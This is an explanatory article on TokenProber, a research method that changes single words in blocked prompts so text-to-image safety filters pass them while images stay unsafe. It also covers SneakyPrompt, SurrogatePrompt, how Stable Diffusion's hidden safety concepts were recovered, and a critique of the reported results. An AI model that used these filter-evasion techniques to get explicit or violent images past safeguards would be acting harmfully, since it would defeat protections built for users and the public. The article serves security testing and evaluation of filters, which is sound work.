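# TokenProber: testing the safety filters of text-to-image models by changing single words

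## How image generators are filtered, and how the filters were tested before TokenProber

TokenProber is a method for testing the safety filters of text-to-image models, which produce images from a user's written description, called a prompt. Longtian Wang, Xiaofei Xie, Tianlin Li, Yuhan Zhi and Chao Shen, who work at universities in Xi'an and Singapore, introduced it in a paper of the same name in May 2025. Many public generators come with a safety filter, or safety checker, a separate program that blocks prompts or finished images it rates as unsafe. Researchers usually label such content NSFW ("not safe for work"), which covers sexual, violent and hateful imagery and some political imagery.

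The method starts from a prompt that a checker blocks. It changes a few words and tests whether the new version gets past the checker while the generator still produces an unsafe image. If both happen, the new version is an adversarial prompt.

Wang and colleagues treat this as a question of robustness, meaning how stable a checker's verdict is when the input changes a little. Write M(p) for the image that the generator makes from prompt p, and F(M, p) for the checker's verdict, with 1 for "blocked". The checker is robust at a blocked prompt p if, for every variant p′,

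‖M(p) − M(p′)‖ < ε implies F(M, p′) = F(M, p).

If the image stays nearly the same, the verdict should stay the same. The test used in the paper is looser than the formula because it accepts any variant whose image is still unsafe, even if that image doesn't resemble the one the original prompt would produce.

### From prompt to image

Stable Diffusion, the open generator used in most of this research, works in two stages. First, a text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to place images and captions in one numerical space, where an image and a fitting caption lie close together. Then an image model starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the embeddings. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) describes the underlying design,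 in which the model denoises a compressed version of the image and takes in the text through cross-attention layers. Working on the compressed version greatly reduces the computation needed.

The image model works only from the embeddings of words. A string of letters that appears on no list of explicit terms may still have an embedding close to that of an explicit term. A filter that compares spellings can therefore pass a prompt that the generator treats much like an explicit one.

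TokenProber tests only filters, but the survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) discusses them alongside two other safeguards, red-teaming and concept erasure. In red-teaming, testers search for harmful prompts in advance. Concept erasure alters the generator so that it can no longer depict certain things.

### Three kinds of checker and five examples

Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) knew of no existing classification of these filters when they wrote *SneakyPrompt*, an earlier study of the same problem, so they sorted them by whether they check the text, the image, or a combination of the two. Wang and colleagues adopt this scheme and test five openly available checkers that together cover all three kinds. They treat a checker's output as a safety score, which is the estimated probability that the content is unsafe, so a higher score means less safe content.

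Text-Match, the simplest of the five filters, checks the prompt before an image is generated and blocks it if it contains a word from a fixed list. It works well for the words on its list, but it doesn't check the image or consider context, and it misses explicit terms that aren't listed. Wang and colleagues identify the incomplete list as the main weakness of text-based checking.

Text-Classifier also works on the prompt alone, but it is a trained model and can react to a whole phrase. Its developer tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on Reddit posts. According to the model card on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, *Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa-base for NSFW Classification* was trained on 14,317 posts to detect text "considered inappropriate and unprofessional". The card's sample sentence is a sarcastic remark about someone humiliating himself in public, and the model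 gives it an NSFW score of 0.9989, although an image generator would not produce an unsafe picture from it. The score reflects how closely a text resembles an improper forum post, which is only loosely related to what an image generator would make from it.

Two checkers classify the finished image without using the prompt. According to Yang and colleagues, NSFW-Classifier sorts images into "porn", "sexy" and "normal" and blocks the first two groups. CLIP-Detector works on the image's CLIP embedding rather than its pixels. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier*, the documentation of a data-cleaning tool that includes this detector, describes it as a small neural network that outputs a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the image is to be sexually explicit. Wang and colleagues cite a public image collection as its training data. Ecosyste.ms' *NSFW Data Scraper*, a copy of that collection's description, lists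 three sexual categories and two harmless ones and includes a warning that the data are "noisy". Neither checker has a category for violence or hatred, so a gory image can trigger them only if it happens to resemble the sexual images in their training data.

The fifth checker, which the paper calls Text-Image-SD, ships with Stable Diffusion. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out its operation from the public code:

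1. The generator produces an image, and CLIP's image encoder turns it into an embedding v.
2. The checker computes the cosine similarity between v and each of 17 stored embeddings c₁ to c₁₇. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Each stored embedding stands for one unsafe concept and comes from a short piece of text.
3. Every concept has its own threshold tᵢ. If cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ for even one of them, the user gets a black image.

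The checker also has three "special care" concepts, which represent depictions of children. When an image lies close to one of them, the thresholds for the 17 main concepts drop, making the checker stricter.

The "text" in Text-Image-SD is the stored text behind the 17 concepts. Like the two image checkers, this filter does not use the user's prompt, so rewording the prompt can affect its verdict only by changing the generated image.

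### What the built-in checker looks for

Stable Diffusion's developers published the 17 concepts only as embeddings, without the words behind them. Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a note for the model card, describes the concepts as "intentionally hidden". In October 2022, Rando and colleagues recovered the words by running a long list of candidates through CLIP and looking for embeddings that matched. They recovered 15 of the 17 exactly and the other two almost exactly, and a list later found in a little-known repository confirmed the result.

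All 17 concepts concern sex or nudity. The filter does not block violence or gore, even in images of children, because the special-care concepts only tighten the thresholds for the main ones. Anyone who had built an application on Stable Diffusion and relied on its filter for general safety had no documentation of this gap.

Rando and colleagues also found that the checker can miss the kind of content it is meant to catch. An embedding summarises a whole image, so an image with many harmless details can end up far from the stored concept even though one part of it is explicit. The team suggests cutting the image into parts and checking each separately, or retraining CLIP so that explicit content has more influence on the embedding.

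The checker also blocked harmless images. It blocked 8 of 15 images of Donald Trump in a swimsuit but none when the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden or an unnamed man or woman, apparently because CLIP places pictures of Trump near one of the stored concepts. The paper recommends three practices from computer security: open documentation of filters, a public and regularly updated record of their known failures, and a contact to whom outsiders can report new ones. The developers replied that they had hidden the concepts to spare users the explicit words. Rando and colleagues accept that as a valid reason but don't think it justifies the secrecy. Their own result supports them, since a dictionary search was enough to reveal the concepts.

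### Automatic search for weak words

Rando and colleagues wrote their test prompts by hand, for one filter. Automatic methods already existed for testing text classifiers, such as programs that label film reviews as positive or negative. These methods swap a few words for synonyms and check whether the classifier changes its answer. Wang and colleagues use two of them for comparison, PWWS and TextFooler, both from 2019.

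Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) describe probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. They first measure each word's saliency, which is how far the classifier's confidence falls when an "unknown" marker replaces the word. For each word, they then find the synonym that lowers the confidence most and weight that drop by the word's saliency. They make the replacements from the highest weighted score down until the label changes. On film reviews, this reduced one classifier's accuracy from 86.55% to 5.50% while replacing fewer than 4 words in 100.

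TextFooler follows a similar plan with a plainer ranking. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, delete each word in turn and record the change in the classifier's score for the correct label Y:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w).

The words with the largest I(w) are replaced first. Each replacement has to be a close synonym and the same part of speech, and the new sentence has to stay close in meaning to the original. The deletion test needs only the classifier's scores, not knowledge of its internals, and TokenProber uses a version of it.

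Both methods preserve the meaning of the text, which is enough for a film review. But an image generator turns the text into a picture, and neither method checks the picture. Yang and colleagues raise three objections to using such methods on image filters. A prompt that passes the filter may no longer produce an unsafe image. The methods may need many queries (requests to the generator and its checker), which cost money on a commercial service. And because a generator starts from random noise, a prompt that works once may fail the next time.

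Their own method, SneakyPrompt, uses the generated images to guide its search. It first identifies the sensitive words in a blocked prompt with a word list or, if the list finds nothing, with a deletion test like the one above. It then chooses replacements using reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices according to rewards and penalties. The program receives a penalty when the filter blocks an attempt and otherwise a reward equal to the CLIP similarity between the new image and the original prompt, so the search favours images that still match that prompt. Yang and colleagues tested SneakyPrompt on several open filters on Stable Diffusion and on the closed filter of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's commercial generator at the time. They also built a harmless version of the test, in which the filter blocks cats and dogs and the prompts describe pets, so that others can study the mechanism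 without producing anything offensive. The paper first appeared in May 2023 and was published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

A few months later, *SurrogatePrompt* (Ba, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) replaced the learning procedure with a language model. The method isolates the sensitive part of a prompt, uses the language model to find other ways to express it, and submits the results to the generator. The main target was Midjourney, a commercial service on which the researchers found that existing methods did not work. They reported the weaknesses to Midjourney in August 2023 and to Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in March 2024. Both companies acknowledged the findings.

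Ba and colleagues also suggest why these attacks succeed. A filter learns from examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, while a generator learns its own associations between words and pictures from vast numbers of captioned images without those labels. As a result, the filter will pass some prompts that the generator turns into unsafe images. The attack's success is consistent with this hypothesis but doesn't prove it. Wang and colleagues start from much the same idea.

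### Passing the filter and keeping the content

SneakyPrompt and SurrogatePrompt both focus on replacing the explicit part of the prompt, because text filters block explicit words. Those words are also very often what leads the generator to an unsafe image, so a replacement with a distant meaning gets past the filter but tends to produce a harmless picture. If the meaning is close, the picture stays unsafe, but the replacement may itself be on the word list or trigger the classifier just as strongly. Image checkers pose a similar problem, since the picture has to change enough to lower the checker's score while still containing the unsafe content the checker is meant to detect.

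Wang and colleagues describe this as a dilemma and trace many false successes to it, meaning prompts that a method reports as adversarial although their images are harmless. SneakyPrompt's reward was meant to prevent this by favoring images similar to the original description, but an image can match the setting and people in a prompt and still lack the one element that made it objectionable. A developer who counted such cases as failures would be trying to fix errors the filter had not made. TokenProber therefore tries to preserve the explicit meaning and looks for the filter's weakness by changing other words, which should have little effect on whether the image is safe.

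## How TokenProber works and what access it needs

By the definition above, a checker is robust if prompts that produce nearly the same image get the same verdict. An adversarial prompt breaks this rule because its image is still unsafe but the checker lets it through. A second checker and then human reviewers decide whether an image is still unsafe. Wang and colleagues never set a value for ε, the permitted difference between two images, or compute that difference.

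The definition of robustness covers only one kind of error. A checker that blocked every prompt would be perfectly robust because its verdict would never change, but it would be useless. Interpreting a robustness result therefore also requires the checker's false alarm rate, which TokenProber does not measure.

### The argument from disagreement

TokenProber builds on the idea, already familiar from SurrogatePrompt, that a filter will pass some prompts that the generator turns into unsafe images. Wang and colleagues argue that this is inevitable because any two machine learning models will give different answers on some inputs unless they are identical in every respect. They extend the argument to generators of text, video and audio, saying that someone can get around a checker as long as it and the generator disagree.

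That conclusion is too strong. A checker that errs only by blocking harmless images disagrees with the generator without letting anything unsafe through. Even if some prompts do get unsafe images past the checker, the argument doesn't show how far they are from a given blocked prompt. They might be a word or two away, or they might be long strings that no search would find in 60 attempts. Only experiments can settle that, so the argument is just a reason to run them.

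A generator produces images but does not sort them into safe and unsafe, so it has no decision boundary of its own to compare with the checker's. The paper uses "the generator's boundary" to mean the line between prompts whose images people would find acceptable and prompts whose images they would not. To locate that line automatically, TokenProber compares the score of the target checker, which is the one under test, with the score of a surrogate checker, a second image classifier.

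The surrogate follows the design in *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023), a study of how often image generators produce unsafe pictures. It consists of small classifiers on top of CLIP and takes only the image as input. Its developers labelled 800 generated images by hand and trained it on 480 (60%) of them. The labellers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The classifier was right about 90% of the time and detected 78% of the unsafe images.

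This classifier was trained only on generated images, which makes it better suited to judging them than a classifier trained on photographs. Wang and colleagues also expect it to approximate the generator's boundary well for that reason. That expectation is less well supported, because the classifier learned how a few annotators labeled 480 images and nothing about which prompts produce which images.

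Later measurements support that modest claim. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested the same classifier on a larger set of generated images, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed images and false alarms. The classifier scored 0.815 on sexual images, against 0.727 for Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, but only 0.533 on violent images and 0.225 on hateful ones. It is a reasonable reference for sexual imagery but close to useless for hateful imagery, so TokenProber has little to guide it when the seed prompt (the blocked prompt from which a test starts) is hateful.

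The TokenProber paper credits the idea of a surrogate boundary to earlier work on fairness testing, *Latent Imitator* (2023). Xiao, Liu and colleagues, including TokenProber co-author Tianlin Li, looked for pairs of people who differ only in a protected attribute such as gender but receive different decisions from a classifier, for example on a loan. They generated synthetic records, had the classifier label each one, and fitted a simple boundary to those labels. Because the fit was only approximate, they then tried points on both sides of the boundary. Their surrogate therefore learned to imitate the classifier from the classifier's own outputs. TokenProber's surrogate does not learn from the generator in this way, so the earlier work supports it less than the citation suggests.

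### Finding the words to change

TokenProber first checks each word of the seed prompt against a fixed list of explicit sexual, violent and discriminatory terms. Words on the list score 1 and are treated as sensitive (the paper calls them "dirty"), and all other words score 0. The method assumes that the sensitive words carry the unsafe content, so it tries to keep their meaning.

Discrepant words are harder to find. They are not explicit, yet they push up the target checker's score much more than they affect the image. To measure this, the method removes one word w at a time, generates a new image I from the shortened prompt p∖w, and has both checkers score the result. With SC_r for the surrogate's score and SC_t for the target's, the discrepancy of the word is

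Dc(w) = SC_r(p∖w, I) − SC_t(p∖w, I).

A large positive value describes a situation in which the surrogate still rates the image unsafe and the target has become much less sure.

Invented scores for a prompt with two candidate words, A and B, show how TokenProber chooses between them. Without A, the surrogate gives 0.8 and the target 0.4, a discrepancy of 0.4. Without B, the surrogate again gives 0.8 but the target gives 0.7, a discrepancy of 0.1. TokenProber picks A because its discrepancy is larger. The surrogate rates the image about equally unsafe whichever word is removed, but the target's score depends heavily on A and only slightly on B.

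The formula uses only the scores after removal, although the idea concerns a change. This makes no difference to the ranking. If we subtract the surrogate's drop from the target's drop, we get

[SC_t(p) − SC_t(p∖w)] − [SC_r(p) − SC_r(p∖w)] = Dc(w) + SC_t(p) − SC_r(p),

and the last two terms are the same for every word in the prompt. Sorting by Dc therefore gives the same order as sorting by how much more the target's score falls than the surrogate's.

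The paper's explanation of discrepant words is confusing. It first describes them as words that the generator treats as harmless but the checker flags. A paragraph later, it looks for the opposite, cases that the checker passes but the generator renders as unsafe. The two descriptions are consistent if the first is about the word itself, which the checker is oversensitive to, and the second is about the prompt without that word.

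The ranking measures different things for different checkers. Text-Classifier takes the prompt as input, so removing a word affects its score directly. For checkers that take only the image, removing a word affects the score only by changing the generated image, which can also vary between runs. The paper does not mention fixing the noise or averaging over several images, so a word could rank first partly by chance. Text-Match outputs only yes or no, and it blocks any prompt that contains a listed word. As long as a listed word remains, every unlisted word gets the same target score, and the surrogate's score alone determines their order. The "discrepant" word in such a prompt is the one that contributes least to the unsafe image, and it reveals no weakness in Text-Match.

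This analysis takes two checker queries per word, or 30 for a prompt of 15 words. To limit the number of queries, Wang and colleagues run it only once, on the seed prompt. By default, they then allow changes to only the top-ranked discrepant word.

### The search

The second stage is a form of fuzzing, a technique from software testing in which a program makes many small changes to an input and watches for a failure. Each round of the published algorithm goes as follows:

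1. It picks some of the sensitive words at random and replaces each with the candidate closest in meaning. This gives one new prompt.
2. It picks from the discrepant words and replaces each with the candidate furthest in meaning. It makes this change on top of the first, which gives a second new prompt.
3. The generator produces an image for each new prompt, and both checkers score it.
4. If the target scores a prompt below 0.5 and the surrogate scores it above 0.5, the search stops and reports that prompt as a potential adversarial prompt.
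5. Otherwise it compares the two new prompts with the current one and keeps whichever has the largest gap, SC_r − SC_t.

If no prompt has met the stopping rule after 60 rounds, the algorithm returns the best prompt so far, which counts as a failure. The algorithm measures closeness in meaning by the cosine similarity between word embeddings, and it takes candidates from a list of common English words. If the list has no good match for a sensitive word, even the closest candidate may have a quite different meaning, and the unsafe content can disappear.

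Choosing the prompt with the largest gap doesn't always bring the search closer to its stopping point. Suppose one new prompt scores 0.95 with the surrogate and 0.60 with the target, and another scores 0.70 and 0.52. The search keeps the first because its gap is 0.35 rather than 0.18, although the second is much closer to passing. This happens because the gap grows when the surrogate scores the image as more unsafe, as well as when the target scores the prompt as less unsafe. The search also always moves to the best available option, so it can get stuck at a prompt that no single further step improves.

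The printed algorithm also leaves unclear where new variants come from. It looks up replacements for the original words, so if the candidate lists are fixed, the same word would get the same replacement in every round. A prompt with one sensitive and one discrepant word would then have only a handful of versions, and sixty rounds would mostly repeat them with new random noise. Wang and colleagues say they filled the lists by random selection, which would give more variety if they drew new lists during the search, but they do not say when they drew them. The timing matters to a developer because a checker that fails when one word changes has a different fault from one that fails on the fifth image of the same prompt.

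The rule also requires every checker to produce a score from 0 to 1 with a natural cut-off at 0.5. This suits a trained classifier, but Text-Match has no such score, and Stable Diffusion's own filter uses a separate threshold for each concept. The paper does not explain how TokenProber turns these verdicts into probabilities.

If the surrogate rates a harmless image as unsafe, the search can stop on a false success, which human reviewers can remove when they check the reported images. If the surrogate misses an unsafe image, the search continues, even when the target missed the same image. Nobody reviews those cases, so the method can overlook real failures. This is most likely when both checkers have the same weaknesses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate must not share the target's weaknesses, but the surrogate, CLIP-Detector and Stable Diffusion's filter all rely on CLIP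 to represent the image.

Qu and colleagues also match the surrogate to five kinds of content (sexual, violent, hateful, shocking and political), while several of the target checkers look only for sexual content. A change of words that turned a sexual scene into a violent one could meet the stopping rule against such a checker, and human reviewers would rightly confirm the image as unsafe. The checker would have missed the image because it wasn't designed to detect violence, so the remedy would be a broader checker rather than a more stable one.

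### One example from the paper

Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a single prompt and four scores from a checker that blocks at 0.5.

| Version of the prompt | Checker's score | Verdict | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with a sensitive word | 0.53 | Blocked | Unsafe |
| Sensitive word replaced by a made-up string | 0.46 | Passed | Harmless |
| Sensitive word replaced by another sensitive word | 0.51 | Blocked | Unsafe |
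| A neutral function word changed as well | 0.48 | Passed | Unsafe |

The second row shows the false success that TokenProber tries to avoid, in which the prompt passes because nothing unsafe is left in it. In the last row, a sensitive word remains and the image is still unsafe, but changing a small grammatical word that a person would not expect to affect safety lowers the score below the threshold.

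Changing the word moved the score by only 0.03, though the paper describes the word's influence as outsized, and the final prompt passed by 0.02. The original prompt's score was also close to the threshold. All four scores lie within 0.07 of each other, and the harmless version's score differs by only 0.02 from that of the unsafe version that passed. A threshold of 0.47 would have classified all four prompts correctly, but it might also have blocked many harmless prompts elsewhere. Still, this suggests that the weakness in this example lies as much in a checker that barely separates safe from unsafe prompts as in one peculiar word. The example shows that a small change can reverse a decision when the score is already near the threshold, but it provides no evidence that the method can reverse a confident one.

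### What was new

Ranking words by removing them was already common practice. Ren and colleagues did it in PWWS, Jin and colleagues did it in TextFooler, and Yang and colleagues used it as a fallback in SneakyPrompt. All three rankings use a single model's score, so they find the words that model relies on. In an unsafe prompt, those will often be the explicit words.

TokenProber's ranking subtracts the score of a second checker. A word that lowers both scores equally does not rise in the ranking, so the formula favours words that affect the target's score but not the image. The ranking also includes words that older methods skipped. Jin and colleagues, for example, do not replace function words such as "the" and "when" because they want to keep sentences grammatical, but the word that changes the verdict in the example above is a function word.

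Comparing models to expose their errors is called differential testing, and it predates TokenProber (2025). *DeepXplore* (2017) starts from an input on which several neural networks agree, then alters it to raise most of the networks' confidence in that answer while lowering the confidence of one. It already maximises a difference between scores, but it needs the networks' gradients, which show how each output responds to small changes in the input. *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2020) removed that requirement. Its program changes an image one pixel at a time and keeps the changes that widen the score gap between a tested model and a surrogate. TokenProber's contribution was to use the score gap to rank the words of a prompt, and to apply it to the filters of image generators.

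The older work also treated disagreement differently. Matos Júnior and colleagues give the example of two networks that steer a car and respond differently to the same altered picture of a road. Whichever network is wrong, the engineers have found a problem. TokenProber counts only the cases in which the surrogate classifies an image as unsafe and the target classifies it as safe, so in effect it assumes the surrogate is right until a person has looked at the image.

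### How much access the test needs

Researchers usually call a testing method white-box if it uses the model's internals, such as its weights and gradients, and black-box if it works from inputs and outputs. TokenProber is black-box in this broad sense because it doesn't use the target checker's weights or gradients. Jin and colleagues use the term in the same way, for a tester who knows nothing about the model's design but receives a confidence score with every answer.

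But the term covers very different situations. Matos Júnior and colleagues distinguish models that return probabilities from models that return only a label, and they note that their own method does not work with labels alone. Yang and colleagues assume an even stricter setting for SneakyPrompt. The tester submits a prompt and gets an image if the filter allows it. If the filter blocks the prompt, the tester gets a black picture or a refusal, with no indication of how close the decision was. Yang and colleagues designed their method to work without the image of the blocked seed prompt, which they call "censored and inaccessible".

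TokenProber depends on information that this stricter setting withholds. Wang and colleagues do not list the method's access requirements, but their formulas imply them. The discrepancy of a word and the gap that guides the search are both calculated from SC_t, the target's numerical score. A verdict of "blocked" alone would not show the search how close a prompt came to passing. Both formulas also use the surrogate's score for the image, which the search needs even for blocked prompts, and these are the majority at the start. A text checker such as Text-Match acts before the generator runs, so a blocked prompt would not normally produce an image, and the tester has to run the generator regardless of the filter's verdict. The experiments also take their word embeddings from each generator's own text encoder, which is an internal part of the system, although Stable Diffusion's is public.

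These conditions resemble a developer's test setup, where one person controls the generator, the checker and the surrogate and can inspect every intermediate result. That person does not need an adversarial prompt to obtain an unsafe image, since the generator will already produce one if the filter is removed. The search helps them diagnose the checker by listing prompts on which it fails and, at best, identifying the words responsible.

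The access also limits what the method's results show. A high success rate in testing means that a tester with this access can find a checker's weaknesses within 60 rounds. It does not show how often an outsider would find them on a live service that returns only images and refusals. The comparison with SneakyPrompt is also uneven, even when both methods have the same number of rounds, because TokenProber gets a score for every attempt, including blocked ones, and a score provides far more information than a refusal.

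## What the authors' experiments found

Wang and colleagues ran their experiments under the conditions TokenProber needs, with open generators, open checkers and a score for every attempt. They used three generators: Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DreamLike. They tested the five checkers one at a time on each generator, so no prompt had to get past more than one checker. They did not test DALL·E, Midjourney or any other commercial service.

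### The seed prompts

The seed prompts came from three existing collections. The first two come from *Unsafe Diffusion*. One consists of sentences from posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board known for toxic content. Each sentence has the grammar of an image caption and a high score on an automatic toxicity rating. The other consists of prompts found by searching Lexica, a website with more than five million Stable Diffusion images and their prompts, for 34 keywords from OpenAI's content policy. The third, NSFW-200, contains 200 prompts that Yang and colleagues generated with GPT-3.5 to test SneakyPrompt.

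Wang and colleagues kept as seeds only the prompts that all five checkers blocked, which left 115 of 500 from 4chan, 78 of 404 from Lexica and 132 of 200 from NSFW-200. Since Text-Match blocked them all, every seed must contain a word from its list. The three image checkers check for sexual content, so most seeds probably produce sexual images, although the collections also cover violence, hatred and politics.

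The selection also removes every prompt that a checker already misses. When Yang and colleagues ran NSFW-200 unchanged, Text-Match blocked all 200 prompts and Stable Diffusion's own filter blocked only 63%. TokenProber's bypass rate measures only how often the search can change a verdict from "blocked" to "passed" while the image stays unsafe, so it does not reflect that difference between the filters.

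Two of the authors independently checked the images and discussed the unclear ones. They resolved all their disagreements, but they do not report how often they agreed at first or whether they knew which method had produced each image. As *Unsafe Diffusion* points out, people's views of what is inappropriate depend on their cultural and social background, so two colleagues may agree more easily than outside reviewers would.

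### How often each checker failed

TokenProber's bypass rate averages about 0.69 over all 45 combinations of generator, checker and prompt collection. SneakyPrompt averages 0.18, SurrogatePrompt 0.10, PWWS 0.08 and TextFooler 0.04. A variant of SneakyPrompt that uses TokenProber's success test, and so keeps searching until the surrogate rates an image as unsafe, averages 0.26.

The abstract reports an average increase of "54%+", which is the difference in percentage points between TokenProber's rate and the mean rate of SneakyPrompt and SurrogatePrompt. The SneakyPrompt variant is a fairer comparison because it uses the same success test as TokenProber, and TokenProber's rate is about 43 points higher. The difference is 50 points or more on the 4chan and Lexica prompts but only 27 on NSFW-200, the collection made for SneakyPrompt.

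| Checker | TokenProber, mean | TokenProber, range | SneakyPrompt variant, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Classifier | 0.55 | 0.28–0.74 | 0.20 |
| CLIP-Detector | 0.61 | 0.45–0.77 | 0.23 |
| Text-Match | 0.62 | 0.43–0.89 | 0.26 |
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | 0.81 | 0.62–0.98 | 0.33 |
| NSFW-Classifier | 0.83 | 0.69–0.98 | 0.25 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the high bypass rates in the last two rows to the checkers not reading the text, but CLIP-Detector doesn't read it either. They credit its better result to training on more than 50,000 image embeddings, which is plausible, though no experiment varies the amount of training data. They also write that TokenProber "always" does better against the checkers in the last two rows, but on Lexica prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion's filter has the lowest bypass rate of the five.

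They also conclude that the choice of generator doesn't affect TokenProber's effectiveness. This is roughly true of the averages (0.71, 0.69 and 0.65), but individual results vary widely. Against Text-Match on NSFW-200, TokenProber reaches 0.89 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.61 with version 1.5. Text-Match uses the same word list in both cases, and TokenProber takes its word embeddings from the same text encoder, so the difference has to come from the images or the random choice of candidate words. A developer who changes the generator behind a filter can't assume that the old bypass rate still applies.

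### False successes, time and queries

About 4% of the prompts that TokenProber reported as adversarial produced harmless images, compared with 49% for SneakyPrompt. This difference reflects how the two tools test for success more than how they search. SneakyPrompt has no second checker and accepts an image that passes the filter if its CLIP similarity to the original prompt reaches 0.26. The paper does not report the false success rate of the SneakyPrompt variant, which would separate the effect of the success test from that of the search.

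TokenProber took an average of 148 seconds and 17 queries to find an adversarial prompt, compared with 374 seconds and 9 queries for SneakyPrompt and 1,862 seconds and 44 queries for its variant. SneakyPrompt needed few queries partly because its false successes ended the search early. Each SneakyPrompt query took about 42.5 seconds, compared with 8.5 for TokenProber. Wang and colleagues attribute the slower queries to SneakyPrompt's reinforcement learning. But Yang and colleagues describe only one small network update per query, so some of the extra 34 seconds may come from how the software was written or run.

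TokenProber's figures also seem to leave out its preliminary word analysis, which takes two checker queries per word. With DreamLike and Text-Match, the mean is 7.85 queries, which could include the analysis only if the average seed had no more than three words. The search times also suggest that the analysis was left out. A fixed amount of time at the start would raise the time per query more in short searches, but it stays near 8.5 seconds in both short and long ones.

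The limit of 60 is ambiguous too. The published algorithm tests two new prompts in each of up to 60 rounds, so a failed search should use 120 queries. In one test against Text-Classifier, 44% of the searches failed, and the average over all searches was 35.74 queries. If each failed search had used 120 queries, the average would have been at least 52.8. Either the search stopped after 60 prompts, or the authors counted each round as one query. If they counted rounds, TokenProber could test up to twice as many prompts as SneakyPrompt, which was limited to 60 queries.

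The headline query counts, 25.50 for TokenProber and 47.51 for the variant, are probably not comparable. According to the paper, they cover successful searches only, but the variant's count may include failures. With Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Text-Match, the variant failed on about 73% of seeds, and at 60 queries each those failures would account for 44 of its reported mean of 45. TokenProber's figures for DreamLike can't include failures in this way. It failed there on about a third of seeds against Text-Match, which would contribute 19 queries to the mean, but the reported mean is only 7.85.

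### Which parts of the method matter

Wang and colleagues tested what each part of TokenProber contributes by removing or reversing parts and running each version on 100 randomly chosen seeds. They used two checkers for this ablation study, Stable Diffusion's own filter and Text-Classifier.

| Version | Stable Diffusion's filter | Text-Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Random word changes | 0.71 | 0.46 |
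| Sensitive words left unchanged | 0.80 | 0 |
| Discrepant words left unchanged | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Sensitive words changed to distant ones | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Discrepant words changed to close ones | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The random version changes any word, whether or not it is sensitive or discrepant, but otherwise uses the same search and the same two checkers. It still achieves more than four-fifths of the full method's bypass rate against both targets. It also does much better than the SneakyPrompt variant, which averaged 0.33 and 0.20 against these checkers in the main experiment, although the samples differ. Much of TokenProber's success therefore comes from making many attempts and using both checkers' scores to choose between them, rather than from identifying particular words.

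Part of even the random version's success may come from the noise each image starts from, rather than from the changed words. Yang and colleagues found that adversarial prompts that had passed Stable Diffusion's filter once passed it again only 69% of the time. The same variation could let a blocked prompt through on a later attempt. The ablation has no version that resubmits the original prompt 60 times, which would show how much the word changes add.

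With only 100 prompts, some of the differences in the table could be due to chance. A rough standard error for the difference between two bypass rates p₁ and p₂ is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/100 + p₂(1 − p₂)/100].

A difference of less than about two standard errors is weak evidence. Against Stable Diffusion's filter, the full method beats random changes by 0.15, which is 2.6 times the standard error of 0.057, so the advantage is probably real. Against Text-Classifier, the lead is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.070, so chance could explain it. These standard errors assume that the two groups of prompts are independent. If every version ran on the same 100 seeds, a prompt-by-prompt comparison would be more precise, but the paper does not include the results needed to make one.

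The two checkers respond to different changes. When TokenProber doesn't change the sensitive words, it never gets past Text-Classifier, which checks those words directly. The same version has a bypass rate of 0.80 against Stable Diffusion's filter, because changing other words can alter the image enough to pass. The full method's rate is 0.06 higher, a difference of only about one standard error.

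For Text-Classifier, changing the discrepant words adds little. Changing only the sensitive words gives a rate of 0.52, and changing both kinds gives 0.56, a difference well within chance. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' main argument that changing sensitive words is not enough and that the discrepant words are a checker's real weak points. The ablation does support their argument for Stable Diffusion's filter, where leaving the discrepant words unchanged cuts the rate by 0.50.

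In the table, changing discrepant words to close ones gives 0.34 against Text-Classifier, which is clearly worse than not changing them at all. This is hard to explain because each round also tests a prompt without that change, so the extra attempt should do little harm. It would do harm if the limit applied to prompts instead of rounds, because the extra prompts would then take up half of the allowed number.

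The authors also varied three settings:

- **Number of attempts.** Raising the limit from 20 to 60 increased the bypass rate, as one would expect.
- **Number of discrepant words.** Allowing up to five to change, instead of one, lowered the rate. The authors had expected that it might raise the rate, and they explain the drop by the prompt moving too far from its original meaning.
- **Candidates per change.** Testing five instead of one raised the rate from 0.86 to 0.91, about one standard error, while the average number of queries rose from 25.74 to 86.20.

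### Why SneakyPrompt did better in its own paper

SneakyPrompt's original results differ greatly from those in the TokenProber paper. The table compares them for the same generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the same prompt collection, NSFW-200, although Wang and colleagues used only 132 of its prompts.

| Checker | SneakyPrompt, as first published | SneakyPrompt, as rerun | SneakyPrompt variant | TokenProber |
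|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-Match | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Text-Classifier | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| NSFW-Classifier | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| CLIP-Detector | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.92 |

SneakyPrompt also reached 57% on DALL·E 2, which the TokenProber experiments do not cover.

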